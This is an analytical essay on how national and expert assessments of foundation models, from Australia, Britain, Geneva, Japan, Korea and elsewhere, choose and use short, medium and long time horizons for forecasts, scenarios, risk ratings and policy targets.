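# National assessments of the opportunities and risks of foundation models over short, medium and long time horizons

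## National assessments of foundation models and their time horizons

A national assessment of foundation models is a study, written for a government or parliament, of how this kind of artificial intelligence (AI) may affect a country's economy, society and security within a stated period. These periods range from two to twenty-five years. Governments began to ask for such studies around the start of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. A statement about 2030 in one of these studies may be a prediction, an imagined scenario or a goal the government has set, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

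A foundation model is a model trained on very large amounts of data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's faculty survey of ten technologies, contrasts this with older machine learning, which generally required a new model for each new problem. A large language model is a foundation model that works mainly with text. It learns from its training data which words tend to follow which, and uses these patterns to generate new text. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound.

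A single foundation model can affect the work of many ministries. In *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing from the British government's AI Council, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) wrote that these models differ from earlier AI in capability, accessibility and scale. The same model can tutor a pupil and summarise a patient's records, and people can use it without specialist skills. Few organisations can afford to build one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialised chips running for some 100 days, according to reports cited by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. In *Mapping sovereign capability to build ‘foundational’ AI tech*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, counted at least 125 foundation models worldwide, 73% of them from the United States and 15% from China. For Britain and Australia, using these models to raise productivity therefore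 raises the question of dependence on foreign suppliers. It also raises questions of security, because progress in AI had already created new means of both cyber attack and cyber defence, as Lawrence and colleagues noted.

### Who makes the assessments

Science academies write for ministers who want a quick reading of the evidence. Australia's *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) assessed opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years. The Australian Council of Learned Academies convened the work with three other academies, and the Chief Scientist published it. Foresight units write for policy teams. Britain's Government Office for Science, for example, builds scenarios that departments use to test their plans. Parliamentary offices, such as Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, brief legislators, who often have to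 question a minister's proposals without a department's staff to help them.

British officials and agencies prepare a classified National Security Risk Assessment for use inside government, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the version for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations outside it. Some influential assessments come from outside government. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), experts from the Stanford review briefed senior officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence community in the past year. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a foundation that writes largely for diplomats. In its *Acknowledgements* (2026), GESDA thanks the Swiss Confederation and the canton and city of Geneva as its founders and public contributors.

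### Forecasts, scenarios, risk ratings and targets

A forecast is a statement of what will happen by a date, with or without a probability. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review forecasts that within five to ten years, more workers will have AI built into their work or will lose their jobs to it. This forecast is weak because it doesn't specify how many more, so almost any outcome in the early 2030s would confirm it.

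A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, given without a claim that it will occur. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does not estimate how likely each of its futures is. The British team distinguishes risk, where more data and calculation can yield probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. That is defensible, though a reader who must divide one budget among several futures will still give them weights, which nobody else will see. The key findings also include forecasts. They state flatly that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and the team expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier market. Readers will be able to check these forecasts in 2030 in a way that they cannot check the scenarios.

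A risk rating scores the likelihood and impact of a defined event within a set period. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They base the scores on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes, so the scores don't describe a typical case. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, which means a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

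British officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts, but they plot both on one scale. If the yearly chance is constant, a likelihood score of 4 means roughly 1% to 6% a year for a natural hazard and 2.5% to 13% a year for a malicious act. Two risks in the same square of the chart can therefore differ in yearly likelihood by a factor of about two and a half.

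That chart does not list AI as a separate risk. The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears away at the economy, security or way of life, and covers it alongside 25 others in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote the analysis, left out likelihood scores because they think probabilistic methods work less well on systemic and enduring risks. Officials can say whether a flood happened within a five-year period, but they may never be able to name a day on which the effects of AI "occurred". The register still covers AI indirectly, for example where it speeds up cyber attacks and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

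A policy target states what a government intends to bring about. China's targets are the clearest example. The State Council of China's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets a target penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also sets a goal for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. In English translation, these goals are in the future tense, like forecasts (the rate "will exceed 70%"). Official English coverage is more careful. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) says that China "aims" to reach them.

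If the rate is 60% in 2027, a forecaster who had predicted 70% would have been wrong, whereas the State Council would have missed a goal. Missing the goal would be evidence about Chinese policy and capacity, but little evidence about anyone's skill at prediction. It could also be hard to establish that the goal was missed, because the passage in which the State Council set the percentages doesn't define what counts as penetration.

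### How assessors choose a horizon

Sometimes the client sets the time horizon, as in Australia, where the question put to the academies specified two, five and ten years. Assessors who can choose the period often base it on how long their evidence is likely to hold. The UK government extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years on the grounds that officials could assess them with confidence over that time, but kept malicious risks at two years because attackers change their methods quickly. By that logic, AI-enabled crime should be assessed over a short period, however long AI's effects on society may last.

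The purpose of an exercise can instead call for a longer horizon. In the workshop guide that accompanies the chronic risks, the UK government asks participants to start one year ahead and work outwards through rings: 2 to 3 years for first-order consequences, 3 to 5 for second-order and 5 to 20 for third-order. One of its worked examples starts with ransomware designed by AI. Firms try to hire more defenders, but the labour market has too few, so many firms stay exposed. A study that stopped at the first ring would miss the resulting damage, which comes from a skills shortage as much as from AI.

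GESDA chose 5, 10 and 25 years because it wants to find fields whose development people can still influence. It publishes the results in its Science Breakthrough Radar. The fifth edition drew on 2,500 scientists in 40 areas of research, according to GESDA's *A Letter from the Chairmen*. The core of the method is an online workshop of two to four hours. Participants receive questions beforehand about which breakthroughs lie ahead, which obstacles stand in the way, and when researchers might overcome them. GESDA does not seek a consensus on the most likely future, and its writers include disagreements in the published briefs. The briefs are still easy to mistake for forecasts because the writers use the present tense. For the ten-year horizon, GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* says, without a "may" or "could", that "AI agents acquire more powerful world models".

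GESDA also surveys researchers and turns their answers into a score called Anticipation Potential. Since GESDA averages with equal weights at every level, the score reduces to

Anticipation Potential = (R + S + T + O) / 4

where R is the expected impact on research, S the impact on people, societies and the planet, T the time until major advances arrive, and O how open the field's direction still is. A longer wait raises the score. GESDA is explicit that it measures scope for action and that urgency runs in the opposite direction. Generative AI, the branch that produces new text, images or code, accordingly does poorly: GESDA reports that researchers regard it as transformative but already mature. A minister who took the radar for a list of urgent problems would be reading it nearly backwards.

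Other assessments give no years. *Now, Later, and Lasting*, whose authors include a founder and leaders of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, describes "immediate, longer-term, and far-reaching" effects. It argues that the field has split between people who study present harms and people who study distant ones, and that both kinds of work are critical. The Stanford review has sections headed "Over the Horizon", also undated. Leaving out the years avoids false precision, but it makes the statements hard to check, and they can still become outdated. In September 2025 the Stanford review put AI agents over the horizon and listed their weak memory and reliability as major limits. Nine months later the Government Office for Science described increasingly autonomous agents as part of the present.

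The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of experts, shows how much the choice of time horizon matters. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. A government that asked only about the next two years would have ranked AI near the bottom of its list.

### Rolling and fixed-date horizons

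A rolling horizon, such as "the next five years", starts at the date of writing, while a fixed-date horizon ends in a named year and so shortens as time passes. The Australian report of March 2023 used rolling horizons, so readers today have to count from that date. Its two-year horizon ended in March 2025, and its five-year and ten-year horizons will end in March 2028 and March 2033.

Britain's scenarios look ahead to a fixed date, 2030, so their horizon shortens as time passes. That date was about seven years away when the Government Office for Science did its original research between April and September 2023, and about four years away when it published the rewritten scenarios in June 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) accordingly describes them as covering the next four years. The rewritten scenarios could draw on three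 more years of evidence and had to look only about half as far ahead. "By 2030" can also mean the first day of that year or the last, and a difference of one year matters more when it is a quarter of the whole period. China's horizon has shrunk further. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* recounts that Beijing set out its ambition to be a global AI leader by 2030 in a 2017 plan, thirteen years ahead.

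With a rolling horizon, successive editions look the same distance ahead, so readers can see whether expert opinion has shifted. But the end date moves later with each edition, so every edition can forecast the same breakthrough as ten years away. A fixed date lets readers check the forecasts once that date arrives, and it lets departments plan for the same year. If a team keeps the date for too long, though, an assessment meant to cover the medium term ends up describing the near future.

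| Assessment | Periods or dates | Convention | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues, Australia | 2, 5 and 10 years | Rolling, from March 2023 | Expert review |
| Government Office for Science, UK | 2030 | Fixed date | Scenarios |
| UK government, risk register | 2 years (malicious), 5 years (other) | Rolling | Risk ratings |
| UK government, chronic risks | 1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years | Rolling | Workshop exercise |
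| GESDA, Geneva | 5, 10 and 25 years | Rolling | Range of expert views |
| Stanford Emerging Technology Review, US | "Over the Horizon"; 5–10 years for jobs | Mostly undated | Expert review |
| World Economic Forum | 2026, 2028 and 2036 | Rolling, with the years named | Survey ranking |
| State Council of China | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Fixed dates | Policy targets |

### Capability, adoption and institutions

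A single end date has to cover processes that move at very different speeds. Model capability has recently moved the fastest. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can finish on its own about half the time. Drawing on METR's work, the Government Office for Science put task length at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months. The measure covers only software work, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. Even so, the increase makes some distant horizons look odd. GESDA's *Machines and language* lists "human-like complex reasoning" by multimodal systems under its 25-year horizon, but in June 2026 the Government Office for Science described systems that already reason through multi-step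 problems and surpass experts in certain domains.

Capability may not keep improving at this pace. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026) points out that most technologies advance in bursts, with long stretches of gradual improvement between them. AI had slow periods from 1974 to 1980 and again from the late 1980s into the 1990s, when results fell short of what enthusiasts had promised.

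Individuals and firms adopt foundation models at different speeds. Individuals took up ChatGPT very quickly, with roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and around 800 million by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Firms have more to settle before they rebuild their work around a model, including cost, engineering and whether customers and staff will accept it. The World Economic Forum's *The hard part of innovation* (2026) argues that innovations falter between demonstration and broad adoption, where costs rise and institutions hesitate. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives the example of the printing press. Gutenberg had his press in 1452, but more than 150 years passed before Dutch publishers produced the first successful newspapers, which became sustainably profitable because they used less paper. The Government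 Office for Science expects barriers to adoption in all of its scenarios, including those in which capabilities advance rapidly.

Law and infrastructure change even more slowly. Copyright owners sued AI developers in 2023 and 2024 over the use of their work as training data. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review records that one major case had settled for $1.5 billion by September 2025, and that it would set no precedent because it ended out of court. Stanford University expects the expansion of clean energy to take decades. It expects the American effort to regain a foothold in chip manufacturing, which Congress funded in 2022, to take years if not decades.

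AI capability can change far more in five years than a power grid can. At the recent rate, task length would double about twenty times in five years, a millionfold increase. That figure mainly shows that five years is too far ahead to extrapolate the trend, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A grid takes decades to rebuild, so planners already know much of what they will have in five years. Slow-changing infrastructure can also limit capability, since developers need chips and electricity to train larger models. The British team partly accounts for this by putting capability and adoption on separate scales and counting shortages of computing power among the possible limits on capability, but it assesses every scale for the same year, 2030.

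## Australia's rapid expert review for two, five and ten years

In February 2023 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, asked for a report on large language models and multimodal foundation models. The National Science and Technology Council, which advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science, commissioned it from Australia's academies, which had only weeks to complete it. They had to assess the models' opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, and give examples of strategies that other advanced economies had adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT. ChatGPT was about three months old, so the academies had only a few months of foreign policy to review.

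The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which the country's five academies give joint advice, convened the review. The four lead authors were Genevieve Bell (an anthropologist who had spent 18 years in Silicon Valley), Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. According to *Generative AI* (Dela Cruz, 2023), there were also 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. Nine of those 31 people were researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which Burgess and Thomas helped to direct. Anyone assembling a team at such short notice would probably have done the same, but it meant that a large part of the expertise came from one research community, with its own sense of which risks matter.

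The team delivered its report on 24 March, at most 51 days after the request. The Chief Scientist published it 69 days later, on 1 June, by which time nearly a tenth of the two-year period had passed.

The government released a discussion paper on AI regulation on the same day, which may explain the wait. The paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI*, identified possible gaps in Australian regulation and proposed options for filling them. It described the academies' report as "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward".

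### What a rapid expert review contains

A rapid expert review is a short, peer-reviewed synthesis of evidence and expert opinion, written in weeks. Australia developed its version in 2020, when Alan Finkel, then Chief Scientist, convened a forum of researchers to answer the government's urgent questions about Covid-19. Finkel described each report as a synthesis of the latest evidence on a single issue (Inspiring NSW, 2020). The National Science and Technology Council later replaced the forum with a standing series of reports. Australia's Chief Scientist says these give ministers timely answers to specific questions. An earlier report in the series covered the skills that the space industry would need.

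Reviewers save time by leaving out steps that a full literature review would include. In health care, for example, according to the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Rapid evidence reviews*, the agency's reviewers do not usually search several databases, formally grade the quality of each study or pool results statistically, though they do send the draft to at least one outside reviewer. A team writing about ChatGPT in March 2023 had few studies of the chatbot's effects to search for or grade, so much of the report had to rest on expert judgement.

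A rapid review is better suited to questions that existing evidence can help answer than to long-range forecasts. In 2020 a researcher asked about the coronavirus could look for existing evidence, however incomplete, but nobody has evidence from 2033 yet. The further ahead a minister asks a review to look, the more it relies on opinion rather than a synthesis of evidence, and peer reviewers can check the reasoning but not the facts.

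Rapid reviews normally exclude recommendations. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) opens with a description of the institution's formats that makes the reason fairly clear. In a "rapid expert consultation", specialists give their own views on a narrow topic and make no policy recommendations. A consensus study represents the position of the National Academies as a whole and typically includes recommendations. An institution that tells a government what to do has to weigh costs and competing interests and agree on wording its members can accept, which is hard to do in seven weeks. Husic's second question offered a partial way round the restriction, because the academies could show a minister his options by describing what other countries had done, without endorsing any of them.

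### How the authors handled the three periods

Bell and colleagues called it "almost impossible" to forecast opportunities accurately over ten years. They identified "impact spaces", areas of the economy and society where they expected the models to matter, rather than making specific predictions. A minister can use these to decide where to look, but not to learn what will happen there or when within the ten years.

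The review sorted risks by breadth instead of by date, into technical risks, contextual and social risks, and systemic risks. If a model gives the wrong dose for a drug, for example, the technical risk is the error itself, which comes from how the model works. The contextual and social risk depends on who is using the model and where, because the same error is harmless in a classroom exercise but dangerous on a busy ward. A systemic risk arises if most of the country's hospitals depend on the same two or three foreign models, so that one error recurs everywhere and nobody can easily change supplier.

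These classes of risk overlap in time. Some systemic risks do take longer to develop than technical ones, because a model can make mistakes on its first day, while a whole health system takes years to become dependent on it. But the National Academies expected false and biased outputs to persist to some degree for some time, despite developers' efforts to reduce them. Some systemic risks were also present from the start, since American companies already supplied most of the world's foundation models.

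Only a few of the review's statements specify a timeframe. The clearest is a forecast of a shortage of AI skills over two to five years. The timing of a skills shortage is easier to predict than that of most effects of AI because training takes a known time. A student who began a three-year degree in 2023 would not graduate until about 2026, so enrolments had already determined much of the domestic supply for the first half of that period. The government could still bring in skilled workers from abroad, which is quicker. The forecast also extended an existing shortage. *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report for the same academies, had found that demand for data scientists and other AI specialists was outstripping supply.

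Bell and colleagues made a mistake in another dated statement, giving 161,000 as the number of new AI specialists that the world would need by 2030. The figure comes from CSIRO Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency, which estimated in 2019 that Australian industry alone would need up to that many. Australia has about 0.3% of the world's population, so its proportional share of a global need for 161,000 would be around 500 people, which a single large university could train. The corrected figure supports the forecast of a shortage far better.

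The report's closing sentence also gives a time frame, calling for a stronger public understanding of generative AI so that Australia can manage the technology's development and use "over the next five years". ACOLA welcomed the release on 1 June in a statement that attributed almost the same sentence to its board chair, Richard Holden, but with "in the coming years" instead of the five years. The statement also asserted that emerging technologies, including AI, "will create more jobs than any lost". This employment forecast has no date or probability, and it is odd given the report's strong reluctance to forecast. Australian modellers only examined the question in detail later.

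### Should the authors have given more dates?

The best reason for leaving out dates is that they would have implied more precision than the evidence allowed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only ten days before the academies delivered their report. Any forecast in March 2023 of the share of Australian firms using AI by March 2028 would have been a guess, and people tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a guess from an official report. The National Academies complain of this in work on jobs. They call broad forecasts of AI's effect on total demand for labour "highly speculative", and note that the press reports them credulously. Their example is a widely cited 2017 study by Frey and Osborne, which put 47% of US employment in a high-risk category.

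Past forecasting errors are another reason for caution. The National Academies concede that their earlier report on technology and work, published in 2017, did not foresee the full course of AI's progress. Large language models arrived and spread faster than expected, while fully autonomous vehicles took longer. Because the errors ran in both directions, later assessors could not correct for them simply by shifting every date forwards or backwards.

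Husic could also influence the answer to his own question. How far AI displaces workers depends partly on what governments do about training, competition and regulation, and he was a member of the Australian government. A flat prediction about 2033 would have had to include a prediction about Australian policy. Walsh and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, writing that decisions taken today would ultimately determine AI's future role.

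The minister had asked about timing, but the report largely leaves that question unanswered. A government cannot regulate everything at once, so it needs at least a rough order of events to decide which law to draft first and which training places to fund in the next budget. Sorting risks by breadth helps a government decide who should act, but not what to do first. Engineers and standards bodies can deal with many technical faults, hospital or school regulators with misuse in their own sectors, and the cabinet with dependence on foreign suppliers.

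The difficulty of predicting ten years ahead also doesn't justify saying little about the next two. The two-year period, which ended in March 2025, was the only one of the three to end while Husic was minister. Much of what would matter in those two years was already visible. Many people were using ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was on sale. The review could have said which effects were likely by 2025, which would probably take longer, and with how much confidence it made each prediction.

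None of this would have required false precision. Assessors can put events in order without dating them, give a wide range of years, or make a forecast conditional on policy ("if the government passes no new law, then..."). The US committee did some of this. It expected the largest near-term consequences in knowledge work and slower progress in robotics, and it thought AI was unlikely to outcompete people in nearly every field in the near future. "Near future" is vague, but a minister can still plan around the judgement that AI will affect translators and paralegals before plumbers. The Australian review was right to refuse to make precise ten-year forecasts, but I don't think it was justified in refusing to make two-year ones.

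### The size of GPT-4

The clearest sign of the report's haste is its figure for the size of GPT-4. Bell and colleagues write in the body of the report that GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters, but in a footnote that its size is unknown. Parameters are the values that a model learns in training, and their number is a common measure of its size. The earlier GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the figure in the text implies that GPT-4 was about 570 times larger.

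The number was an internet rumour. In *GPT-4*, the Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's writer accepts responsibility for making it go viral on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rejected it in a January 2023 interview, and Futurism reported that he called it "complete bullshit". On 15 March, nine days before the academies delivered their report, a Fortune (2023) article mentioned his earlier irritation with the "GPT-4 rumor mill". OpenAI then declined to disclose the model's size. The Decoder later relayed a press report of about one trillion parameters, roughly six times as many as GPT-3. If that is right, the figure in the Australian report was about a hundred times too high.

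The footnote suggests that somebody on the team knew the size was undisclosed, but that nobody corrected the text. Seven peer reviewers did not prevent the error either. With another week, an editor would probably have noticed that the page contradicted itself.

The mistake does not affect the three classes of risk, but it could mislead a minister about the cost of training models and about how they will develop. Larger models generally cost more to train, so a reader who believed the figure would have thought an Australian rival to GPT-4 even less feasible than it was. The mistake would also distort forecasts, because extrapolating from a 570-fold increase between two generations of model leads to very different conclusions about 2028 than extrapolating from a sixfold increase.

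### What slower academy studies gain

The same council and the Chief Scientist had commissioned the 2019 report, which took far longer. Walsh and colleagues held workshops from September 2017 to August 2018 and published the report in July 2019. They received about 70 written submissions, on subjects from mining to Indigenous data sovereignty. They were also able to propose policies, including a national AI strategy, an independently led body to coordinate work on AI, and an ethical certificate for low-risk consumer products such as home assistants.

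The 2019 report took longer to prepare than the rapid one but gives no more dates. It belongs to a series meant to guide decision makers "through the decade ahead", and within that decade it distinguishes only short-term to medium-term disruption from long-term growth, without attaching years to either. It also had fewer peer reviewers, with three compared to the rapid report's seven.

The earlier study made the later one easier to write. Bell was an author of both, and two of her 2019 co-authors, Toby Walsh and Iven Mareels, also took part in 2023. The team could finish its review in seven weeks partly because some of its members had already spent two years on the earlier study. If a government commissioned only rapid reviews, they would eventually have less earlier work to draw on.

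The American study was slower still. Congress requested it in the defence act for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the committee held its only in-person meeting in March 2023, the month the Australians delivered their review. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger, the study took three years and was released in November 2024. The ten committee members had a narrower task than the Australians, covering productivity, jobs and education but not democracy, geopolitics or national security. This allowed them to explain how AI might raise or lower the value of particular kinds of expertise, and to set out three scenarios for this.

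| Study | Time taken | People | Peer reviewers | Periods | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | At most 51 days | 4 lead authors, 24 contributors | 7 | 2, 5 and 10 years | Foreign examples; format normally excludes recommendations |
| Walsh and colleagues | 22 months from first workshop | 7 authors, about 70 submissions | 3 | "The decade ahead" | National strategy and independent body |
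| National Academies | About three years | 10 committee members | 9 | "Near term" and "coming decade" | Six groups of "opportunities" to influence AI's effects |

The Australian report was prepared quickly, but that cannot be the main reason it gives so few dates, because the American committee worked for three years and reached much the same view of prediction. Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) quotes the committee's view that it is "impossible" to predict exactly how AI and its effects will develop. The committee advised policymakers to allow for "wide error bands" and to choose policies that would hold up under a variety of technical advances and timetables.

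Slow studies have their own weakness because the technology changes while the committee deliberates. The National Academies describe GPT-4 as one of the systems released "just over the past year", although the model was 20 months old when their report came out. The Australian report was ten weeks old when it was published, so its account of the technology was more current, apart from the rumour.

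Long reviews can miss errors too. The National Academies' report had nine reviewers and two further experts who oversaw the review, but it still contains an inconsistency. In their summary, the National Academies cite estimates that AI could double the growth rate of US gross domestic product from about 1.4% to 3%. In the conclusion, the same percentages describe the growth of productivity, the output per unit of input. The two growth rates can differ because an economy can also grow by employing more people.

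The American committee's main proposal for dealing with uncertainty was that the government track AI's capabilities, adoption and effects on workers in close to real time, partly with data that companies such as LinkedIn and the payroll firm ADP already hold. Rapid reviews could serve a similar purpose if governments repeated them. In the three years that the American study took, a team working at the Australian pace could have answered the two-year question about twenty times and corrected the first review's figure for the size of GPT-4.

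## Expert surveys that estimate when developments will arrive

Husic had asked the Australian academies when developments would arrive, and they mostly declined to answer. Other governments ask hundreds or thousands of specialists and publish the median answer. Japan has done this about every five years since 1971 with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method.

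### The steps of a Delphi survey

Organisers first write topics, which are short descriptions of future developments that a respondent can put a date on. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of Japan's science ministry, reports in its *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) that 96 experts in eight panels settled on 836 topics for this latest Japanese survey.

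The organisers then choose respondents. In 2019 NISTEP relied mainly on its standing network of specialists, and added organisations that panel members recommended. Respondents pick the topics they want to answer and rate their expertise on each as high, medium or low. They need only have read specialist books on the subject, or heard experts talk about it, to choose "low".

In the first round, everyone answers alone. The organisers work out the median date for each topic and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. They show these results to the same people and ask the same questions again. They can repeat this until the answers settle, but NISTEP stops after two rounds. Some people drop out between rounds. NISTEP's 2019 survey had 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second. Finally, the organisers publish a date for each topic.

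Experts who answer separately can disagree more freely than in a meeting, where a junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous professor. NISTEP lists this freedom from status and authority as a strength of the method, but says that minority opinions get buried, which makes breakthroughs hard to detect.

### An invented example

Suppose that organisers ask seven experts when AI will draft most of the routine letters that town halls send out.

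| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2029 |
| B | 2028 | 2030 |
| C | 2030 | 2031 |
| D | 2032 | 2032 |
| E | 2035 | 2033 |
| F | 2040 | 2035 |
| G | 2050 | 2050 |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2032** |
| **Middle half** | **2028–2040** | **2030–2035** |

When seven answers are put in order, the median is the fourth. Under one common rule, the middle half runs from the second answer to the sixth. Organisers prefer the median to the average because one extreme answer barely affects it. If G had said 2090 instead of 2050, the average would have been almost six years later, but the median would not have changed.

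Between the rounds, the range covering the middle half of the estimates shrank from 12 years to 5, so the group looks much more certain. But the experts had learned only what the others thought, nothing new about AI. If AI is drafting most of the letters by 2028, B will have given up the right answer, and the group's second range will have excluded a year that its first range barely included.

Convergence improves an estimate if people are correcting mistakes, for instance if F had overlooked several towns that already use such a system. If people change their answers because they dislike disagreeing with the group, the estimate only looks better. The published median and range would be the same in both cases.

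Real second rounds work much like this one. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) compares the two rounds of Japan's 2015 survey. The median moved in only about a fifth of topics, usually to a date two or three years later. The spread narrowed in about half of them, to around five years. The second round therefore changed the experts' apparent agreement more than their dates. Some published ranges are much wider. *Future Prospects for Quantum Science and Technology* (Gamo, 2019) gives a median of 2035 for one type of quantum computer in the 2019 survey, with the middle half of estimates running from 2030 to 2042.

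### AI in the Japanese surveys

More than 4,700 experts answered the twelfth survey, according to the news site Kyakkan Nihon's *Predicting the Society of 2050* (2026). None of the five topics they rated most important was about AI. Recycling materials in battery manufacturing came first, and three of the other four concerned floods or weather.

The number of AI topics has nevertheless grown. In *Trends in Foresight on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all of NISTEP's past topics for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 14 in the 1992 survey, none in 2010, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest. The latest survey also had more topics overall than the one before, so the share that mentioned AI rose only from about 4% to 5%. A keyword search also misses topics that describe AI in other words, such as automatic translation.

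Even so, the zero in 2010 matters, because a Delphi survey can't produce a date for a development that nobody put on the list, however many people answer it. Kishimoto and Tomizawa date the current AI boom from about that year, so the panels were writing their topics just before it began. The panels also choose topics a few years before the results come out, so the list reflects earlier concerns.

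Kishimoto and Tomizawa also report how important respondents thought each AI topic was. Scores across all the surveys range from 30 to 90. In the latest survey, using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86, stopping the spread of disinformation 85, general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses specialists 79, and a personal AI for every individual 63. Halving working hours might well depend on specialist-level AI, so it is a little odd that it scored higher. Respondents rate each topic separately and are not asked to make their ratings consistent.

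Current events also affect importance ratings. Kyakkan Nihon reports that, on a scale of 0 to 2, the score for a portable infection sensor rose from 1.00 in NISTEP's 2019 survey to 1.44 in its 2021 follow-up, after the pandemic had begun. The rise is a reasonable reaction to a pandemic, but a minister should not read such a score as a settled judgement about the next thirty years.

NISTEP's *About the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2019) sets aside world wars, catastrophic disasters and major changes in the international environment, so the 2019 survey's dates assume that none of these happens. This simplification is harmless for most topics but matters more for foundation models, because a major international change could cut off a country's access to models from foreign suppliers it depends on.

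### When something is possible and when people use it

NISTEP asks for two dates for each topic. The technical date is when the development becomes technically possible somewhere in the world. It can be enough that researchers in a laboratory can see how to do it. The social date is when the development arrives in Japanese society, for example when a product or service has spread in the country. For some topics, it is when Japan has the necessary laws or ethical rules.

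In the 2019 survey, the technical dates clustered in 2026–2030 and the social dates in 2031–2035, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Research on Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Forecasting* (2023). The Engineering Academy of Japan (EAJ, 2022) lists social dates from the same survey for several AI topics. Respondents expected AI to control real-world systems by 2030, fully self-driving cars in 2034, and social agreement on the relationship between people and AI in 2035.

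Asking for two dates prevents a common confusion. If asked for only one, two respondents who agree completely about the technology could give answers ten years apart, because one is thinking of a working prototype and the other of a product in every office. But the gap between NISTEP's two dates combines two delays, because one date is for the whole world and the other is for Japan. Suppose an American company builds a reliable AI receptionist in 2027 and Japanese town halls adopt it widely in 2033. Turning the invention into a service would take some of those six years, and Japan's catching up with the United States would take some. Public money for trials might shorten the first delay, while the second might call for Japanese-language data or a change in procurement rules. NISTEP's definition of "spread" is also vague, because it doesn't specify a share of users.

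Korean researchers have estimated separate arrival dates for different countries, which helps a ministry see whether a technology is developing slowly everywhere or only in its own country. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs national Delphi surveys. *Characteristics of 4th Korean technology foresight* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2012) describes the fourth, which covered more than 600 technologies and looked ahead to 2035. For another study, KISTEP chose 24 technologies, including virtual reality and 3D printing, and asked experts when each would reach its "diffusion point". The experts expected Korea to reach that point before Japan in stem cells but after Japan in gene therapy, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Experts predict gap of 3-5 years with US, Europe and Japan*.

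For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, asked about disruptions instead of technologies and rated each one by likelihood, impact and time to arrival. Separate ratings for likelihood and timing can distinguish a disruption that is close but improbable from one that is nearly certain but twenty years away, which a single median date cannot do. The timing rating is still somewhat ambiguous, because "six years away" might mean six years if the disruption happens at all.

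### Probability panels

The Forecasting Research Institute handles that ambiguity by asking for probabilities. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It counted a system as AGI only if it was on the market and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

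In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread, because the institute asked for them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore not 50% but roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

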